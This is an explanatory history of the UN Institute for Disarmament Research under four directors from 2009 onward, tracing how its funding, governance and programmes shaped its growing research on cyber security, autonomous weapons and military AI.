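# UNIDIR's directors and emerging technology, from Theresa Hitchens to Robin Geiss

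## What UNIDIR is and how far a director can steer it

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a small institute in Geneva that belongs to the United Nations but sets its own research agenda. Its staff study weapons, arms control and international security, mostly for diplomats, and almost all of its funding comes from voluntary payments by governments. Four directors have led it since 2009: Theresa Hitchens, Jarmo Sareva, Renata Dwan and Robin Geiss. Since then, its work on autonomous weapons, cyber security and artificial intelligence has grown from a few separate projects into a standing programme and then a centre on AI. How much of that growth the directors caused depends first on what their post allows them to do.

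### Mandate and governance

France proposed the idea for UNIDIR at the General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, according to a short United Nations history. The institute opened in October 1980 as an interim arrangement within the UN Institute for Training and Research. In 1982 the Assembly made it autonomous and asked the Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament to draft a statute. The Assembly sent the first draft back because its budget advisers found the clauses on finance vague (United Nations, 1984). The Assembly approved a revised version on 17 December 1984, and it took effect two weeks later.

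The statute gives the institute four tasks: to supply fuller data on international security, the arms race and disarmament "in all fields, particularly in the nuclear field"; to promote informed participation by all states in disarmament efforts; to assist ongoing negotiations with objective and factual studies, again with special mention of nuclear arms; and to carry out deeper, forward-looking and long-term research that might stimulate new negotiations. The statute contains nothing about computer networks or autonomous machines, but the fourth task is broad enough to cover them, so a director can take up a new technology without a new mandate. The nuclear emphasis gives traditional arms control a lasting claim to a place in the work programme.

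UNIDIR is autonomous in a fairly narrow sense. Its director and staff are UN officials and work under UN staff and financial rules, but they may not seek or accept instructions from any government or any authority outside the UN. The institute has its own governing board. This arrangement has come under pressure at least once. In a report that the United Nations (2015) circulated to member states, Sareva recalled that the UN Secretariat had proposed in 2012–2013 to merge the UN's research and training functions, and that member states had supported UNIDIR's independence.

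The Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting the Board of Trustees, which is the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters acting in a second capacity. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Secretary-General chooses the Board's 15 members from all regions for their knowledge of the field. The director sits on the Board ex officio. The Board lays down general directives, and it also adopts the yearly work programme and budget and approves the director's report to the General Assembly, but the director drafts all three of these documents. Because the Board has to meet only once a year and works from the director's drafts, it is better placed to stop work on a subject than to start it. It does sometimes try to start work, as in 2013, when it recommended that the Secretary-General commission a study of emerging technologies, with an emphasis on autonomous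 weapons, and that UNIDIR take a research role in the study.

### The four directors

| Director | Country | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Theresa Hitchens | United States | January 2009 to 31 December 2014 |
| Jarmo Sareva | Finland | January 2015 to 2018 |
| Renata Dwan | Ireland | March 2018 to autumn 2020 |
| Robin Geiss | Germany | since 1 April 2021 |

The post has been vacant between directors more than once. Hitchens's first report, which the United Nations (2009) issued in August, dates her appointment to January of that year, about five months after her predecessor, Patricia Lewis, left. Sareva followed Hitchens directly, though the United Nations announced his appointment for only one year. Dwan's departure is easiest to date from her next job, which she started at Chatham House, the London think tank, in November 2020, according to its *Renata Dwan Joins as Deputy Director and Senior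 Executive Officer*.

It is unclear who ran UNIDIR over the following winter. The United Nations' *Robin Geiss* notice presents Geiss as Dwan's immediate successor and dates the announcement of his appointment to 5 February 2021. Vereinte Nationen's *Personalien* (2021), the appointments column of a German journal on the UN, says he took over on 1 April. There was no obvious stand-in, as the director's report on 2020, which the United Nations (2021) published that July, mentions a plan to re-establish the position of deputy director. UNIDIR's *Robin Geiss* page still listed him as director in September 2026.

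### The limits that money sets

UNIDIR has two budgets. The projects budget holds money that governments, foundations and international organisations give for specific research projects, based on proposals and costings that UNIDIR staff write. The institutional budget pays for the director, a handful of core staff, and the accounting, reporting and communications that every project depends on. It is funded by unearmarked contributions, an overhead charge on each project, and the subvention, a small grant from the UN's regular budget. Sareva's 2015 United Nations report breaks the income down for three years.

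| Thousands of US dollars | 2003 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked for projects | 444.8 | 1,303.2 | 2,449.5 |
| Overhead on projects | 166.0 | 292.3 | 322.1 |
| Unearmarked contributions | 313.4 | 500.7 | 373.3 |
| UN subvention | 223.6 | 279.1 | 281.3 |
| Total | 1,147.8 | 2,375.3 | 3,426.2 |
| Earmarked share of total | 39% | 55% | 71% |

Project money was $444,800 of $1,147,800 in 2003, or about 39 per cent. Ten years later it was $2,449,500 of $3,426,200, or about 71 per cent. The second half of the decade was the harder half for the core of the institute: from 2008 to 2013 project money rose by about $1.15 million, while the other three sources together fell by about $95,000. (The annual income tables in the directors' reports use a different method and put 2013 at $3,145,900, so these three years compare with one another and not with figures from those tables.)

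The subvention could not close the gap, because the statute caps it at half of the institute's assured voluntary income. The first budget under the statute requested the maximum, $146,500 from the UN against $293,000 expected from donors. By 2013 the subvention was far below the cap, because voluntary income had grown and the grant had barely changed. According to Hitchens's last report, issued in July 2014 (United Nations, 2014), the subvention equalled 84 per cent of the cost of the director's post alone.

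A director who wants to open a new subject needs someone to write a proposal and a donor interested in funding it. Core staff had little time to write proposals. Sareva complained that he and they spent a disproportionate share of their time looking for money to cover operating costs. From November 2015 a project also needed cash to cover its spending until the donor's last instalment, which often arrives only on completion. Under Umoja, the UN's new administrative and accounting system, a project could borrow in the meantime only from unearmarked funds, which were already short. The Board had endorsed a new post of chief of research, which might have eased some of these problems, but there was no money to fill it.

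Donors can earmark money without dictating the research, though. UNIDIR staff draft the proposals, so a share of 71 per cent is as consistent with a director who picks the subjects and finds donors for them as with one who takes whatever donors will pay for. Hitchens leaned towards the second explanation. In the 2014 United Nations report she described research topics as "being predominantly guided by a handful of donors and their preferences". She was arguing for an alternative that the statute already provides, in which the General Assembly asks UNIDIR for a particular study and the UN's regular budget has to pay for it. The Assembly had made such a request, for a report on Israel's nuclear armament, on the day it approved the statute. Hitchens had an interest in stressing the donors' influence, since she wanted a different source of money. Still, a director has little reason to understate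 her own influence over the agenda, so the complaint deserves some weight.

The dependence outlasted both of them. In 2020, two years after a reform of the institute's funding, donors still earmarked about 84 per cent of their voluntary contributions, according to United Nations figures. The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution, *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, encourages states to drop earmarks or to tie them to a whole programme instead of a project, which would let the institute choose the projects within that programme.

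### Two UN processes that created demand

UNIDIR took up cyber security and autonomous weapons partly because of its directors and partly because states had opened talks on both. The diplomats in those talks needed background papers, briefings and neutral places to meet.

The General Assembly handled ICT security, the UN's usual name for cyber security between states, through groups of governmental experts, which are temporary bodies of state-nominated specialists who study an issue and report back. UNIDIR served as consultant to a group that the Assembly set up in 2011, which reported in September 2013, and to another that met from July 2014 to June 2015. It had done the same for an earlier group. By 2020 the Assembly had two cyber processes running at once, an expert group and a working group open to all states, and UNIDIR supported both. UNIDIR staff and the UN's disarmament office advised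 the two chairs, wrote background papers, compiled the delegations' comments and produced successive drafts of the texts under negotiation.

This is influential work for a small institute, and it is paid. According to the United Nations report on 2020, the regular-budget money for expert-group consultancies was UNIDIR's only dedicated funding for advisory services. But the consultancies follow the Assembly's agenda, which is not especially technological. In 2013–2015 UNIDIR was also consultant to expert groups on confidence-building in outer space and on material for nuclear weapons.

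States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework for restricting particular kinds of arms. These are roughly weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on an exact definition. The talks began with an informal meeting from 13 to 16 May 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. UNIDIR took part as an invited expert. Its staff made a statement on their own research at the 2014 meeting, and in 2020, when the pandemic limited formal sessions, they held a side event and online exercises on human control over the use of force. Invitations to speak carry no fee, so UNIDIR had to find donors for its research on autonomy.

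ICT security now has a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, and UNIDIR runs side events around its meetings (UNIDIR, 2026). On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to draft a text but did not settle whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", November 2026).

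### What a director can do

Hitchens's last report before she left described the priorities for 2015 as the prerogative of the incoming director. The same paragraph included a forecast of at least 20 projects, activities and papers for that year, with an emphasis on continuing the themes of 2014. A new director can set priorities, but mostly for the work that follows what they inherit.

The first way to steer UNIDIR is through its work programme, because whoever drafts it decides what counts as a programme and what to call it. Within months of arriving, Hitchens began to restructure the agenda, which her predecessor had left under three broad headings: global, regional and human security. By 2014 there were five programmes. According to that year's United Nations report, one reason for the structure was that it helps donors focus on their areas of interest. Programme titles are therefore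 partly a way to raise money, since a government that wants to pay for cyber research looks for a heading to put it under.

The statute also lets the director appoint and direct the staff, hire consultants and, with the Board's approval, name senior fellows for up to a year at a time. But in 2008–2009, 14 of the institute's 24 staff were project researchers, and when project money funds a job, the director can usually promise it only until the money runs out.

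The director may accept financial contributions that are unrestricted or that go to an activity the Board has already approved; any others need the Board's consent. UNIDIR's *Our people* page describes the director's job as charting strategic direction, mobilising resources and leading the institute. Judging by the figures above, the director's success in mobilising resources does much to determine the institute's strategic direction.

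Meetings cost less to organise. UNIDIR sits inside the UN, has access to its delegations and does no advocacy, so governments that would avoid a campaign group's seminar may well attend one of UNIDIR's. A director can use a small meeting to try out a subject before there is a programme for it. In March 2014, two months before the CCW meeting, UNIDIR brought together specialists from several disciplines to discuss the weaponisation of increasingly autonomous technologies.

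Finally, a director can speak in public, which can bring the institute into forums where it has had no role. In June 2009 Hitchens became the first UNIDIR director to formally address the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, and she used the visit to Vienna to start talks on regular cooperation with the UN's space office. Such appearances don't need a donor's approval, but they do need travel money, and in 2013 the institute spent a total of $18,400 on institutional travel.

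## Theresa Hitchens and Jarmo Sareva: autonomy and cyber as separate projects

Hitchens specialised in space security, which she had worked on at the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank, before coming to Geneva. In October 2009 she presented UNIDIR's agenda to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Much of her talk, *Disarmament and UNIDIR* (Hitchens, 2009), was about nuclear weapons, small arms and stalled negotiations. She also listed several newer dangers, which included an arms race in space, the weaponisation of cyberspace and the possible emergence of nanotechnology weapons, but not autonomous weapons.

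UNIDIR's work on cyber security dates back to the late 1990s, by its own account in the United Nations report on 2014. Hitchens inherited that work and added to it, while the research on autonomous weapons began under her.

### Five programmes and the Cyber Index

In 2010 Hitchens regrouped UNIDIR's work under five headings. The United Nations report for the year to July 2012 lists them as weapons of mass destruction, weapons of societal disruption (in practice, conventional arms), security and society, emerging threats, and improving processes and practices. Cyber security came under emerging threats, along with outer space. When UNIDIR took up autonomous weapons in 2013, Hitchens put them under security and society, along with disarmament education and the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. She wrote in the United Nations report on 2013 that robotic weapons raise "societal, ethical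 and moral questions" as well as questions about warfare, which is probably why she chose that heading. The two subjects were therefore in different programmes and had different research partners.

On cyber, UNIDIR mostly advised the UN expert groups, held a yearly seminar and produced the *Cyber Index*, published in early 2013. The *Index* surveyed, from open sources, what states were doing in cyberspace and multilateral efforts to prevent conflict there. UNIDIR worked on it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy. Hitchens described it as the first survey of its kind and meant it to start an annual series.

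From January to September 2014 UNIDIR studied how to turn the *Index* series into a lasting online resource for policymakers, and it sought money to build and test a prototype. Work on the tool itself, which became the Cyber Policy Portal, started only in 2017 and was due to be finished by the end of 2018, according to the United Nations report on January 2017 to May 2018. More than five years separated the survey from its successor, a long time for information about state policy to go without an update, and the gap shows how hard it was to maintain a continuous service on project grants.

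### The start of the autonomy project

UNIDIR's work on autonomous weapons began with a seminar on lethal autonomous robots on 23 May 2013, held to bring human rights and disarmament practitioners together. That autumn it gave a briefing on the same subject alongside the First Committee, and in December it and the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian and human rights law, convened experts on armed drones, robots and international law. UNIDIR dated the first phase of its research project, "The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies", from November 2013, six months before states first met on the subject under the CCW.

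The Board of Trustees also proposed a study of emerging technologies in 2013, and it had recommended that states discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW. States took up the recommendation. By 2014, however, the Board had changed its proposed study to one of drones that might also cover other emerging technologies, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014). The Secretary-General's study that followed was about armed drones, and UNIDIR's contribution included a seminar it organised with the UN's disarmament office in June 2015. UNIDIR carried out its research on autonomy separately, with money from donors.

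The project centred on a group of specialists that UNIDIR had first gathered in March 2014. The group met again in May, and UNIDIR then released a first paper, on how to frame the debate. Hitchens planned at least one more meeting and paper that year but warned that anything further depended on new funding. The first phase also covered meaningful human control, ethics and social values, and autonomy at sea.

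Meaningful human control is a proposed standard that requires people to keep a real, informed part in decisions to use force. By 2014 many governments and experts had welcomed the phrase, but nobody had settled what it required. UNIDIR's second paper examined the idea's uses and limits. According to *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014), a summary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, UNIDIR saw the concept as a starting point for discussion that would not by itself answer the technical, legal or moral questions.

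The paper compared meaningful human control with two alternatives. The first would accept a weapon if its users could predict that it would comply with the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The second would require any lethal force to be consistent with what a human intended. UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control was broad enough to include both. That breadth made the term useful common ground for diplomats who disagreed about the details, but it can also hide the disagreement. UNIDIR's staff seem to have seen this problem, since they called for more work on how people control existing weapons and interact with machines, and on responsibility and accountability.

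Kerstin Vignard, the deputy to the director, opened a UNIDIR event in New York in October 2014, according to its programme, *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014). John Borrie, a senior researcher at UNIDIR, spoke about catastrophic accidents in complex systems, and an associate professor from the Norwegian Cyber Force spoke about human control of cyberweapons. The Netherlands and Switzerland paid for the event as part of the autonomy project. That year they gave UNIDIR $394,737 and $277,407 for all purposes, together a little under a third of all voluntary contributions.

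### The crisis of 2015

When Hitchens left at the end of 2014, UNIDIR had money for research but too little to run the institute itself. That summer, the Board had unanimously agreed that this was unsustainable and asked its chair to draw up a long-term plan with the outgoing and incoming directors. Sareva began his one-year appointment in January 2015.

His most urgent problem was Umoja, the new UN accounting system, due on 1 November. Umoja required more cash in reserve and did not support the contracts on which UNIDIR employed most of its people. Unless UNIDIR and the UN Secretariat found another kind of contract, the institute could not keep its researchers after October, even those whose work a donor had already paid for. The core budget for 2016 was $1.3 million. In 2014 unearmarked contributions from states and the subvention had brought in about $756,000 in total, and donors refused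 to pay higher overhead on projects to make up the difference.

In July 2015 Sareva told member states that they had to commit themselves to the institute's future. Otherwise, he wrote in the United Nations report on 2014, they would have to accept that UNIDIR "will cease its substantive operations until such operational stability is secured". The warning was probably more than a tactic, even though a director asking for money has reason to exaggerate. The Board had reached a similar judgment a year earlier, under a different director, and the contract problem had a fixed date.

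That October, Sareva's *Statement during Thematic Discussion on Disarmament Machinery* (2015) to the First Committee dealt almost entirely with UNIDIR's finances, and he said he wished he could have talked about research. By then the old staff contracts had gone, and UNIDIR had set up a Stability Fund, a cash reserve from which projects could borrow. Australia and Switzerland made the first payments, and the fund was full by the end of 2016. The day before the speech, Sareva had learned that UNIDIR could stay in the UN's joint audited accounts for the time being, which saved it the cost of a separate audit. In December 2015 the General Assembly asked for a one-off increase in the subvention and for an independent review, which took place in 2018.

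Some of the savings, such as the downgrading of the deputy director's post in 2011, predate Sareva. Hitchens had tried a staffing structure that would give UNIDIR in-house experts to write funding proposals and build networks. Sareva abandoned it as unaffordable, though by mid-2017 UNIDIR had a chief of research, a post it could not pay for in 2015.

### Autonomy and cyber under Sareva

The second phase of the autonomy project began in February 2015, Sareva's second month in office, so most of the planning presumably took place under Hitchens. It was meant to bring in people whom CCW diplomats seldom heard from, such as company staff and scientists working on the technology. In April 2016 UNIDIR held a two-day meeting in Geneva on safety and unintentional risk, the theme of Borrie's talk in October 2014, and it published a paper on the subject that year.

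For the third phase, in 2017, UNIDIR planned short primers for the new CCW expert group, further meetings of specialists, and exercises in which officials would work through imagined technologies. The exercises were about how a small technical change could affect whether an autonomous system was legal, acceptable or useful. That year, UNIDIR also published a primer on definitions and a report on how cyber attacks could exploit autonomous weapons.

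| Period | Topics of the autonomy project | Director |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 to January 2015 (phase I) | Framing the debate; meaningful human control; ethics and social values; autonomy at sea | Hitchens, to December 2014 |
| February 2015 to January 2017 (phase II) | Safety, accidents and unintentional risk | Sareva |
| 2017 (phase III) | Definitions; cyber vulnerabilities | Sareva |
| 2018 | Artificial intelligence; machine learning in adversarial environments; algorithmic bias | Dwan, from March |

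The primers on artificial intelligence and bias date from 2018, probably after Sareva had left, but the interest in AI was older. In the United Nations report on 2016, he called AI the most important of the neighbouring fields that phase III should draw on.

The cyber work continued separately. In the first half of 2016 UNIDIR and CSIS ran three closed workshops, on norms of state behaviour, on international law and on the spread of malicious software tools, to prepare for a new UN expert group. When that group failed to reach consensus in 2017, UNIDIR used its annual cyber conference, held that year in New York, to discuss what states might do next. A second set of workshops took place in Singapore in September 2017 and at the headquarters of the Organization of American States in February 2018. UNIDIR had already taken a regional approach in its project on international law in cyberspace,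 which began in October 2014, while Hitchens was still director, and led to workshops in Nairobi, Muscat and Seoul.

Sareva also changed the programmes, though it is hard to tell when. His first report, from July 2015, lists four, because the projects on process and practice had moved into the others. A footnote dates the change to 2014, before he took office. Yet Hitchens's last report, from July 2014, still lists five, with work planned under all of them for 2015. Either she dropped one in her final months or Sareva rearranged the 2014 projects when he reported on them. The second seems more likely, since two other programmes have new names in his report. "Weapons of societal disruption" became "conventional weapons", and "emerging security threats" became "emerging security issues". Sareva later added a fifth programme on the UN's disarmament machinery, the forums in which states negotiate,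 but UNIDIR was back to four by 2018.

A less conspicuous change, the regrouping of research topics, mattered more for the technology work. The report on 2014 lists autonomous weapons under "security and society", while the report on 2016 lists them under "emerging security issues", together with cyber security and outer space. The topics remained separate projects with their own funding, but a donor or diplomat interested in new technology could now find them in one place.

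### New direction or continuity

Technology was not among the main priorities Sareva set out when he arrived. Nuclear issues were to feature prominently in 2016, and over the next five years he wanted UNIDIR to play a larger part in the disarmament machinery and to connect its research with economic development, partly because most donors already funded development.

Sareva sounded much more confident in October 2016. In that year's speech to the First Committee, *Statement during Thematic Discussion on Disarmament Machinery* (Sareva, 2016), he reported the first substantial growth in research for several years. But of the four new projects he named, three were about nuclear weapons and one was about drones. He mentioned cyber security and autonomous weapons only briefly, and said that the autonomy work had "gained international prominence". The 2016 publications had a similar balance. Ten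 of the 20 were about nuclear weapons or the materials for making them, two were about cyber security and one was about autonomous weapons. Technology had a larger share of the events, with about seven of 31.

At the end of that year, UNIDIR chose three themes for 2017–2020. One was "addressing dual use", or research on technologies with both civilian and military applications, and it was the nearest Sareva came to a technology agenda of his own. He argued for the theme in an article for *Security Index*, a journal of the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank. According to the PIR Center's notice of the article, *Jarmo Sareva on the essence of emerging technologies* (2017), he counted autonomous weapons, cyber, biological and space technologies, 3D printing and directed-energy weapons as emerging technologies.

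Sareva was concerned about stability between states. Technologies with civilian uses can also serve as weapons, so they may weaken trust and set off an arms race. Many are cheap, which lowers the cost of an attack and makes the weapons affordable for armed groups. They could also weaken deterrence, because it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack and therefore whom to threaten with retaliation. This argument differs from the one in UNIDIR's paper on meaningful human control, which dealt with the part people should play in using a weapon, whoever owned it. Sareva's agenda was also broader than UNIDIR could pay for. The reports on 2016 and on January 2017 to May 2018 include no project on 3D printing or directed-energy weapons.

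The institute did grow after 2014, but the figures need some care.

| Period | Projects | Events | Publications | Income (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13 | 21 | 24 | 3.15 |
| 2014 | 16 | 23 | 17 | 2.45 |
| 2016 | 20 | 31 | 20 | 3.28 |
| January 2017 to May 2018 | 38 | 45 | 40 | 3.18 (2017 only) |

The last row covers 17 months, so its counts of projects and publications are larger than those for a single year would be. Income was $2.97 million in 2015, but UNIDIR's reports switched that year to counting a pledge in full when the donor signs it. Germany's $1.32 million in 2016, for example, includes about $850,000 for work in 2017. Spending, a steadier measure, rose from $2.07 million in 2015 to $2.18 million in 2016 and $2.31 million in 2017, a fairly modest recovery of about 11 per cent in two years.

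Sareva mostly continued existing work. UNIDIR had discussed two of the main autonomy topics of his years, accidents and cyber operations, at the October 2014 event, before he arrived. The *Cyber Index*, the expert-group consultancies and the annual cyber meetings also predated him. The clearest additions were the project on drones, which followed the Board's recommendation and the Secretary-General's study, and the closer attention to AI in the plans for 2017. Moving autonomous weapons into the same programme as cyber security was a small but real change.

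Keeping the work going was still a considerable achievement, and harder than it looks from the steady run of papers. The autonomy project had funding until 2017, but in early 2015 UNIDIR had no valid way to employ its researchers beyond October. Another director might also have solved that problem with the same help from the Secretariat and donors. If nobody had solved it, the project would probably have stopped before the paper on safety, and the later work on AI would have had to start again with new staff.

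## Renata Dwan: a single programme on security and technology

Dwan took over UNIDIR in March 2018 after 12 years inside the UN. Her last post, according to the UN notice of her appointment, was chief of policy and best practices in the peacekeeping departments. She was not a technology specialist, but she knew how to reorganise a UN body, having led several UN-wide reforms, including one on how the organisation helps countries to reform their armies and police. She had also worked for the UN's observer mission in Syria. Before joining the UN, she ran the programme on armed conflict at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

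Dwan arrived during the independent review of UNIDIR's funding and operations that the General Assembly had requested in 2015. Secretary-General António Guterres was due to report on the results later in 2018, but before he did, he gave UNIDIR a long list of new tasks.

### The Agenda for Disarmament

Guterres announced his Agenda for Disarmament, which has 40 actions, on 24 May 2018. According to UNODA's *Securing Our Common Future* (2018), it covers the whole field of disarmament, from weapons of mass destruction to future weapon technologies. Dwan's report for June 2018 to April 2019 (United Nations, July 2019) puts UNIDIR's share at more than 10 of the actions. In an anniversary booklet, UNIDIR (2020) counts 10 that it had to take forward and 16 more in which it had some part.

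The Agenda has three priorities: disarmament to save humanity (mainly nuclear weapons), disarmament that saves lives (conventional arms), and disarmament for future generations (technology). The technology chapter, as reprinted in the United Nations' *An Agenda for Disarmament* (2019), gives several reasons for concern. Remote or more autonomous weapons could make war seem free of casualties, and governments might then use force more readily. If it is unclear who carried out an attack, a state may retaliate without good grounds. The chapter also describes talks between states on some of these issues as "entirely absent or defunct".

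To address this lack of discussion, Actions 27 and 28 call for UNIDIR to help states discuss technological innovation with companies, researchers and other outsiders, according to the 2019 United Nations report. The anniversary booklet adds the related tasks of writing impartial, accessible studies of new weapon technologies and helping states compare how they check that new weapons comply with the laws of war. Action 19 calls for UNIDIR and the UN's disarmament office to help states explore common standards for the transfer, holding and use of armed drones.

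UNIDIR was already working on autonomous weapons and drones, but its director could now cite the Secretary-General when asking donors to fund such work. In her first report, from July 2018, Dwan wrote that support for the Agenda would be UNIDIR's priority and would shape its research, activities and fundraising (United Nations).

### Four new programmes

In June 2018 the Board of Trustees endorsed Dwan's "strategic vision" and approved a three-year research agenda. Its general aim was to find ways to revive multilateral arms control as existing agreements were failing. Dwan also wanted to connect disarmament with conflict prevention and economic development, and to bring more women, young people and private companies into the discussion.

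Dwan organised the research under four programmes. Two of them, on conventional arms (the largest) and on weapons of mass destruction, continued older programmes. A programme on gender and disarmament started in August 2018, and the Security and Technology Programme followed in January 2019, taking over cyber security and autonomous weapons. Sareva had grouped outer space with these two subjects, but it now moved to the programme on weapons of mass destruction, which was renamed "weapons of mass destruction and other strategic weapons". Space had its own programme by 2021.

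The bigger change was to the programmes themselves, which under Sareva had mostly been labels for separate projects. Dwan matched UNIDIR's internal structure to the four programmes, gave each a lead and a multi-year agenda, and invited donors to fund whole programmes. The lead of such a programme can plan work on a subject before there is a grant for it and keep experts on after a project ends.

The Security and Technology Programme had three objectives:

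- to support the development and use of international norms for responsible and safe policy and practice;
- to improve states' understanding of the ways in which digital technology could destabilise relations between them;
- to study how arms control could make use of new technology and also deal with the risks it creates in the development, deployment and use of weapons.

The first objective suited the UN's cyber talks, which were largely about rules for state behaviour. The third was broad enough to cover autonomous weapons, drones and any technologies that emerged later.

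Some of UNIDIR's technology research stayed outside the programme. Staff working on weapons of mass destruction wrote a report on hypersonic weapons with the UN's disarmament office and studied autonomy in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and control nuclear forces. The division was reasonable, since the nuclear specialists knew those systems best, but it means "a single programme" describes UNIDIR's cyber and autonomy work better than its technology research as a whole.

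### The programme's early work

In the same month as the programme, UNIDIR launched the Cyber Policy Portal, a website with short profiles of the cyber policies of every UN member state and of regional and international organisations. It is meant to build confidence by letting governments look up each other's policies and institutions, so that they have less reason to guess at them. By 15 April 2019 the portal had drawn 4,700 users from 143 states and nearly 22,000 page views. In 2020 it had visitors from 206 states and territories, and several governments endorsed it in the UN's open-ended working group on cyber security, according to the United Nations report on that year.

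Dwan inherited the idea for the portal but can take credit for finishing it. More encouragingly, UNIDIR updated the portal in 2020, which it had not managed to do with the *Cyber Index*.

The programme's other early cyber work was mostly meetings. The yearly cyber conference in September 2018, shortly before the programme began, was the largest yet. In January 2019 UNIDIR hosted public hearings of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which was working on norms for states and companies. More than 130 people came.

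The Innovations Dialogue, by contrast, was new. The General Assembly requested it in resolution 73/32 as a yearly seminar on the benefits and risks of emerging technologies. UNIDIR decided to use it for technologies that were not yet on any formal UN agenda, which gave it a chance to examine them before the start of formal talks, which its consultancies follow. The first, in 2019, was about digital technologies and international security. The second, held online in 2020, was about the life sciences and had more than 20 speakers and 600 participants.

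Drones took up much of the programme's first year. Of the seven technology publications that Dwan listed for June 2018 to April 2019, four were about drones, two about cyber security and one about algorithmic bias in autonomous weapons. The drone work included a scenario exercise for policymakers and studies of how armed drones might affect a crisis between states. UNIDIR also began to study swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. One person cannot steer dozens of aircraft individually, so diplomats debating human control have to consider specifically whether that person controls the choice of target, the area, the timing, or only the order to start and stop.

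By 2020 the programme had three lines of work: cyber stability, artificial intelligence and autonomy, and more distant innovations. The second line was now broader than the old autonomy project, which was about weapons. It included AI that helps commanders make decisions, the subject of *Modernizing Arms Control*, one of the year's three main reports. Another, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, was about military AI whose inner workings its users cannot follow. It distinguished between whether people can predict what a system will do and whether they can understand why it did it. The third report was a technical and operational overview of swarms.

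On cyber security, UNIDIR published a report on supply chains, which attackers can use to reach many victims through one supplier. It also held online discussions on how to disclose software flaws and protect critical infrastructure. The third line of work included the life sciences and nanomaterials.

Most of UNIDIR's publications were still on other subjects. The seven technology publications in Dwan's first year were a little under a quarter of the institute's total of 31. The list for 2020 has ten technology titles out of 52, or about a fifth, and two of those ten appear to be the same report on swarms.

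### Contracts, donors and the plan of 83 actions

The United Nations (2018) issued the Secretary-General's report on UNIDIR, document A/73/284, on 31 July 2018, the first such report in more than 15 years. Guterres wanted UNIDIR to plan its research over several years, and he asked donors for multi-year contributions, either unearmarked or "softly" earmarked, meaning tied to a whole programme instead of a project. He also recommended a larger subvention.

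Dwan turned the recommendations into a plan of 83 actions on management, finance, communications and fundraising, and the Board endorsed it in January 2019. By April, UNIDIR had completed 64 per cent of the actions due that year and started another 20 per cent, by its own count. The count gives a small administrative fix the same weight as a major change.

The most important change for researchers was probably the move to new contracts. UNIDIR had employed them as UN consultants, on terms that made it hard to attract and keep good people. In 2019 it began to move them to contracts run by the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which handles hiring and administration for other UN bodies. These were more flexible but cost more. UNIDIR expected to recover part of the cost because UNOPS would also take over most of the paperwork for staff and travel. UNIDIR also hired a communications officer,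 its first in over two decades.

The money is harder to follow, because the headline figure for 2018 is misleading.

| Year | Reported revenue (US$ million) | Spending (US$ million) | Earmarked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.18 | 2.31 | 82% |
| 2018 | 7.51 | 3.14 | nearly 85% |
| 2020 | 6.85 | 6.09 | about 84% |

UNIDIR's reported revenue more than doubled in 2018, Dwan's first year, largely because it included money for later years. UNIDIR recorded $1.2 million from the Netherlands and $3.16 million from Norway in full on signature, although the two governments had pledged the money for 2019 to 2021. Another $1.14 million, from Germany, was for work in 2019. Without these three contributions, revenue was about $2 million, less than UNIDIR spent that year. In its report on 2020, UNIDIR instead counts each instalment in the year it becomes available, so the revenue figures for 2018 and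 2020 are not comparable.

UNIDIR's spending rose by about a third in 2018 and had nearly doubled again by 2020. Not all of the increase went to technology, or even to additional research, because the new contracts were more expensive. The European Union, which was funding a separate project on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, contributed just over $1 million in 2020. Microsoft, which was not on the 2018 donor list, gave $250,000.

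The earmarked share of UNIDIR's funding hardly changed, but it included money for whole programmes as well as for single studies. The Dutch and Norwegian agreements funded programmes, which gave UNIDIR more say over individual projects. This improvement was fragile, because UNIDIR signed no new multi-year agreements for its programmes in 2020, and its existing ones would cover its work only until the end of 2021.

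In the anniversary booklet, Dwan wrote that UNIDIR had doubled its team and tripled its publications in three years. The publications claim seems somewhat overstated, since UNIDIR issued 20 in 2016 and 52 in 2020, about two and a half times as many. The growth of the team is consistent with the rise in spending.

### The subvention

The subvention was $271,900 in 2018. Guterres wanted it to cover the director's full cost, one more professional post, regular briefings for all regional groups of states, and three events a year in countries outside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich. The UN Secretariat put the cost at $649,019, and in 2019 the Board recommended that amount for the 2021 budget. The Board argued that relying almost entirely on voluntary funding exposed UNIDIR to the criticism that a very small number of donor states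 drove its work (United Nations). Hitchens had made a similar complaint five years earlier.

The increase did not come in 2021. Dwan had written in 2019 that she looked forward to discussing it with states around the institute's fortieth anniversary, when the General Assembly was due to pass its five-yearly resolution on UNIDIR. France and Germany submitted the draft resolution, which was circulated in October 2020 (United Nations, 2020). The Assembly adopted it on 7 December 2020 by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Fortieth anniversary of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, 2020).

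In the preamble to its resolution, the UN General Assembly noted "the lack of implementation to date" of Guterres's recommendations on funding and operations. This seems to contradict UNIDIR's report that it had completed or started most of the year's reforms by April 2019. The complaint was most likely about money, since it follows several paragraphs on the institute's finances, and elsewhere in the resolution the Assembly welcomed the increase in research and publications. UNIDIR could change its own programmes and contracts, but only the member states could raise its subvention, so they were partly responsible for the lack of implementation.

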